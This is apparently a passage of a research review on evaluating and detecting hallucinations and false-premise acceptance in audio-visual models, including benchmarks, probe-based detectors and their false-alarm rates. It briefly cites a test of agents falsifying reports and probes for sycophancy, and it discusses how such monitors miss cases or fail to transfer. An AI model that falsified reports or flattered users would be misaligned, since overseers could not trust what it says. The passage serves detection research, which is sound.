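*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines an honest model as one that recognises the limits of what it knows and communicates them, without referring to deception. The test has 12,158 questions that a model can't answer from the accompanying image, and 2,623 of them have a false premise. One of these asks about a blizzard on a snowy tundra, but the picture shows elephants gathering by water.

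Another language model classified whether each response declined to answer, and its labels matched human judgements in 91.4% of a sample. The 28 models declined 21.3% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama 3.2 90B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The average is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer.

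The test also has no answerable questions, so a model that always declines would score 100%. After training on examples of honest refusals, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score rose from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the quality of its reasons for refusing fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Its score on a separate general benchmark dropped by only a point, so it had not stopped answering ordinary questions altogether.

By this definition, a model that accepts the blue polo shirt is not honest, even if it does not intend to mislead. The definition is useful for evaluating products, but it does not distinguish between poor vision, a habit of answering and concealment. MoHoBench uses images without sound and does not examine hidden states.

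### Checking the sounds that a model mentions

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows what the model believes. *REVE* by Song, Kuang and colleagues (2026) checks model-written captions of sound clips for sounds that may not be in the recording, such as thunder when there is only rain. It finds words that name a class of sound, scores each class using the audio encoder's hidden states, and deletes mentions that score below a threshold.

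Deleting every mention would remove the correct ones along with the errors, so Song and colleagues used separate clips to choose a threshold that kept at least 75% of the correct mentions. On test clips captioned by Qwen2-Audio, REVE removed 92.9% of the mentions that the clips' labels did not support and kept 75.6% of the supported ones.

These numbers look better than they might in ordinary use because most of the mentions were unsupported to begin with. Of every 1,000 mentions, 844 were unsupported and 156 supported. Correction left 60 unsupported and about 118 supported mentions, so a third of those remaining were still unsupported. If a better model made only 100 unsupported mentions in 1,000, correction at the same rates would delete 93 of them along with about 220 of the 900 supported ones.

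The 84.4% figure for false mentions is also probably too high, because the labels in AudioSet, the collection that Song and colleagues used, leave out some audible sounds. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they counted 79.7% of mentions as unsupported, while another study of the same model, using more detailed AudioSet labels, counted 31.1% as invented, though the two studies also extracted the mentions differently. REVE's AUC of 0.959 on artificial mixtures, whose contents are known exactly, is better evidence that it detects sounds.

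| Method on Qwen2-Audio captions | Unsupported mentions removed (%) | Supported mentions kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the words | 33.3 | 81.0 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| REVE | 92.9 | 75.6 |
| Separate sound detector, CED-Base | 93.8 | 75.8 |

REVE matches a separate detector while adding only 0.57 milliseconds per clip. The last layer's lower score could reflect a loss of information inside the language model, but a middle layer would be a fairer comparison. The trained readout detects the absence of thunder, so REVE's success doesn't show that the language model itself detected it. REVE removed less from the captions of two other models, 80.1% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 74.3% for SALMONN.

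A readout of this kind could check some of IMAVB's audio questions, such as whether a "loud drumbeat" is present. It would not receive the question's text, so differences in wording could not raise its accuracy. It would not cover premises such as music that resembles an old video game, because there is no sound class for them.

*From Attention to Semantics* (Sun, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting invented sounds without training a classifier. The researchers found that total attention to the audio can be similar for real and invented sounds, so their method examines what the most attended audio tokens represent. It retrieves the sentences whose hidden states are most similar to those tokens, and flags a mentioned sound as invented if too few of those sentences concern it. In one clip, the retrieved sentences supported "water flows" but not "goat baas".

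On Qwen2.5-Omni's captions of AudioSet clips, 59.8% of the flags were correct, and the flags caught 62.3% of the invented sounds. This is accurate enough for choosing which sounds to check again, but not for deleting sounds automatically. Silencing the parts of the recording that led the model to invent a goat removed the goat from the new caption, but it also removed the water, which was real. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by protecting the parts of the recording that supported other sounds.

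Glazer and colleagues trained probes to detect bad transcripts using the last token's hidden state. For Whisper, accuracy was 93.4% on audiobook recordings and 88.1% on a more varied collection. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6% respectively. The probes only had to separate perfect transcripts from the very worst. Transcripts with a single wrong name or number fall in between, so these results probably overstate how well the probes would work in practice.

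### Comparing answers from sound and picture

Another approach compares a model's predictions from different inputs. In *CAD*, short for conflict-aware decoding, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026) run an audio-visual model with sound only, picture only, both, and neither. They measure conflict as

C = g × (D₁ + D₂)/2.

D₁ is the distance between the predictions from sound alone and picture alone. D₂ is the distance between the joint prediction and a weighted mixture of those two. Both distances lie between 0 and 1, and g is close to 1 only when the question depends about equally on sound and picture.

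Conflict alone is a poor reason to intervene, because combining inputs can either cause an error or correct one. In a test on 800 questions, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, when given both inputs, wrongly answered 4.5% of those it got right from each input alone, and correctly answered 8.7% of those it got wrong from each input alone. The method therefore also uses a second score, which checks which answers the runs favour and how strongly. It shifts weight from the joint prediction to the single-input predictions only if both scores support the shift.

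CAD raised the same model's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.1% on AVHBench and from 70.9% to 85.0% on another test of cross-modal errors. An earlier method that weights the inputs by relevance, without measuring conflict, had already reached 81.2% and 80.6%, so most of the improvement comes from the weighting.

CAD would probably do little to correct the answer about the blue polo shirt, because all its runs receive the same false question. The picture-only run would most likely output "red", just like the joint run.

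### False alarms when misleading questions are rare

Half of IMAVB's questions are misleading. Real users presumably make such mistakes far less often, and this changes what an alarm means. If r is the share of questions that are misleading, c the share of those that a detector catches, and f the share of ordinary questions that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are correct = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

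OLA's residualised vision probe is 79.0% accurate. If it errs equally often on misleading and ordinary questions, it flags 79% of the misleading ones (c = 0.79) and 21% of the ordinary ones (f = 0.21). When half the questions are misleading, 79% of those it flags are misleading. But if only 200 of 10,000 questions are misleading, the probe flags 158 of them along with 2,058 of the 9,800 ordinary questions, so only 7% of the flagged questions are misleading. A system that rejected every flagged question would refuse about 13 ordinary questions for each misleading one.

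A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more cases, and the trade-off can be steep. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents that use software tools, the probe for falsified reports has an AUC of 0.979, yet it catches 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. The next table applies these rates to the same 10,000 questions.

| Detector | Misleading questions caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Correct alarms (%) |
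|---|---|---|---|
| 79% accurate on both kinds | 158 | 2,058 | 7 |
| Catches 56.8%, 2% false alarms | 114 | 196 | 37 |
| Catches 18.9%, 1% false alarms | 38 | 98 | 28 |

The borrowed rates are only an illustration. *AgentDecept* reports its false-alarm rate per turn and its detection rate per whole sequence of actions, so a long session would produce more false alarms than the table shows.

On one set of recordings, Sun and colleagues found that only 2.7% of the sounds Audio Flamingo 3 mentioned were invented. The reported rates correspond to 19 invented sounds, of which the detector found 9, with 3 false alarms. Three quarters of its alarms were therefore correct, but it missed more than half of the errors. With so few cases, the result could easily have been quite different.

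When one of IMAVB's probes flags a question, it would make sense for the system to run a second check rather than reject the question automatically. It could show the model only the relevant seconds of film and ask directly what colour the shirt is. These checks would take little extra compute if the probe flagged a few questions in a hundred, but much more if it flagged 22% of them, as the 79% probe would.

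### Probes on new data and new models

A detector also has to keep working when the questions or the model change. Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested their probes on IMAVB alone, so nobody knows how well the probes would work on questions written by real users.

Alpman and Altun studied transfer between text models. They ran 600 unlabelled sentences through an old and a new model, which gives pairs of hidden states aᵢ and bᵢ. After centring both sets on zero, they looked for the rotation R that makes

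Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|²

as small as possible. A probe with weights w on the old model becomes a probe with weights Rw on the new one, without any new labels.

When transferred between models, across 30 pairings of six models, probes for properties of the input, such as whether a request is unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing, measured by AUC. Probes for truthful statements kept 86% at best. For sycophancy, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for a logistic-regression probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for a difference-of-means probe. These drops occurred partly because models often disagree about when to give in to the user, so the correct label differs between models.

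A mismatch probe might transfer fairly well from OLA to a related model, because whether a premise contradicts a film is a property of the input. A probe for the false premises that OLA accepts would be more like the sycophancy probe. Successful transfer of the mismatch probe would not show that it uses information from the film, because a probe that relied on the word "blue" should transfer just as easily.

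The probes were less reliable when the data changed. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts in one collection, the probes flagged a larger share of harmless prompts in another. Alpman and Altun therefore recommend setting the threshold on harmless examples from the intended use. Probes trained on short texts reached an AUC of only 0.72 to 0.76 on documents of about 4,000 tokens. A probe trained on IMAVB's short clips could also be less accurate on a full-length film.
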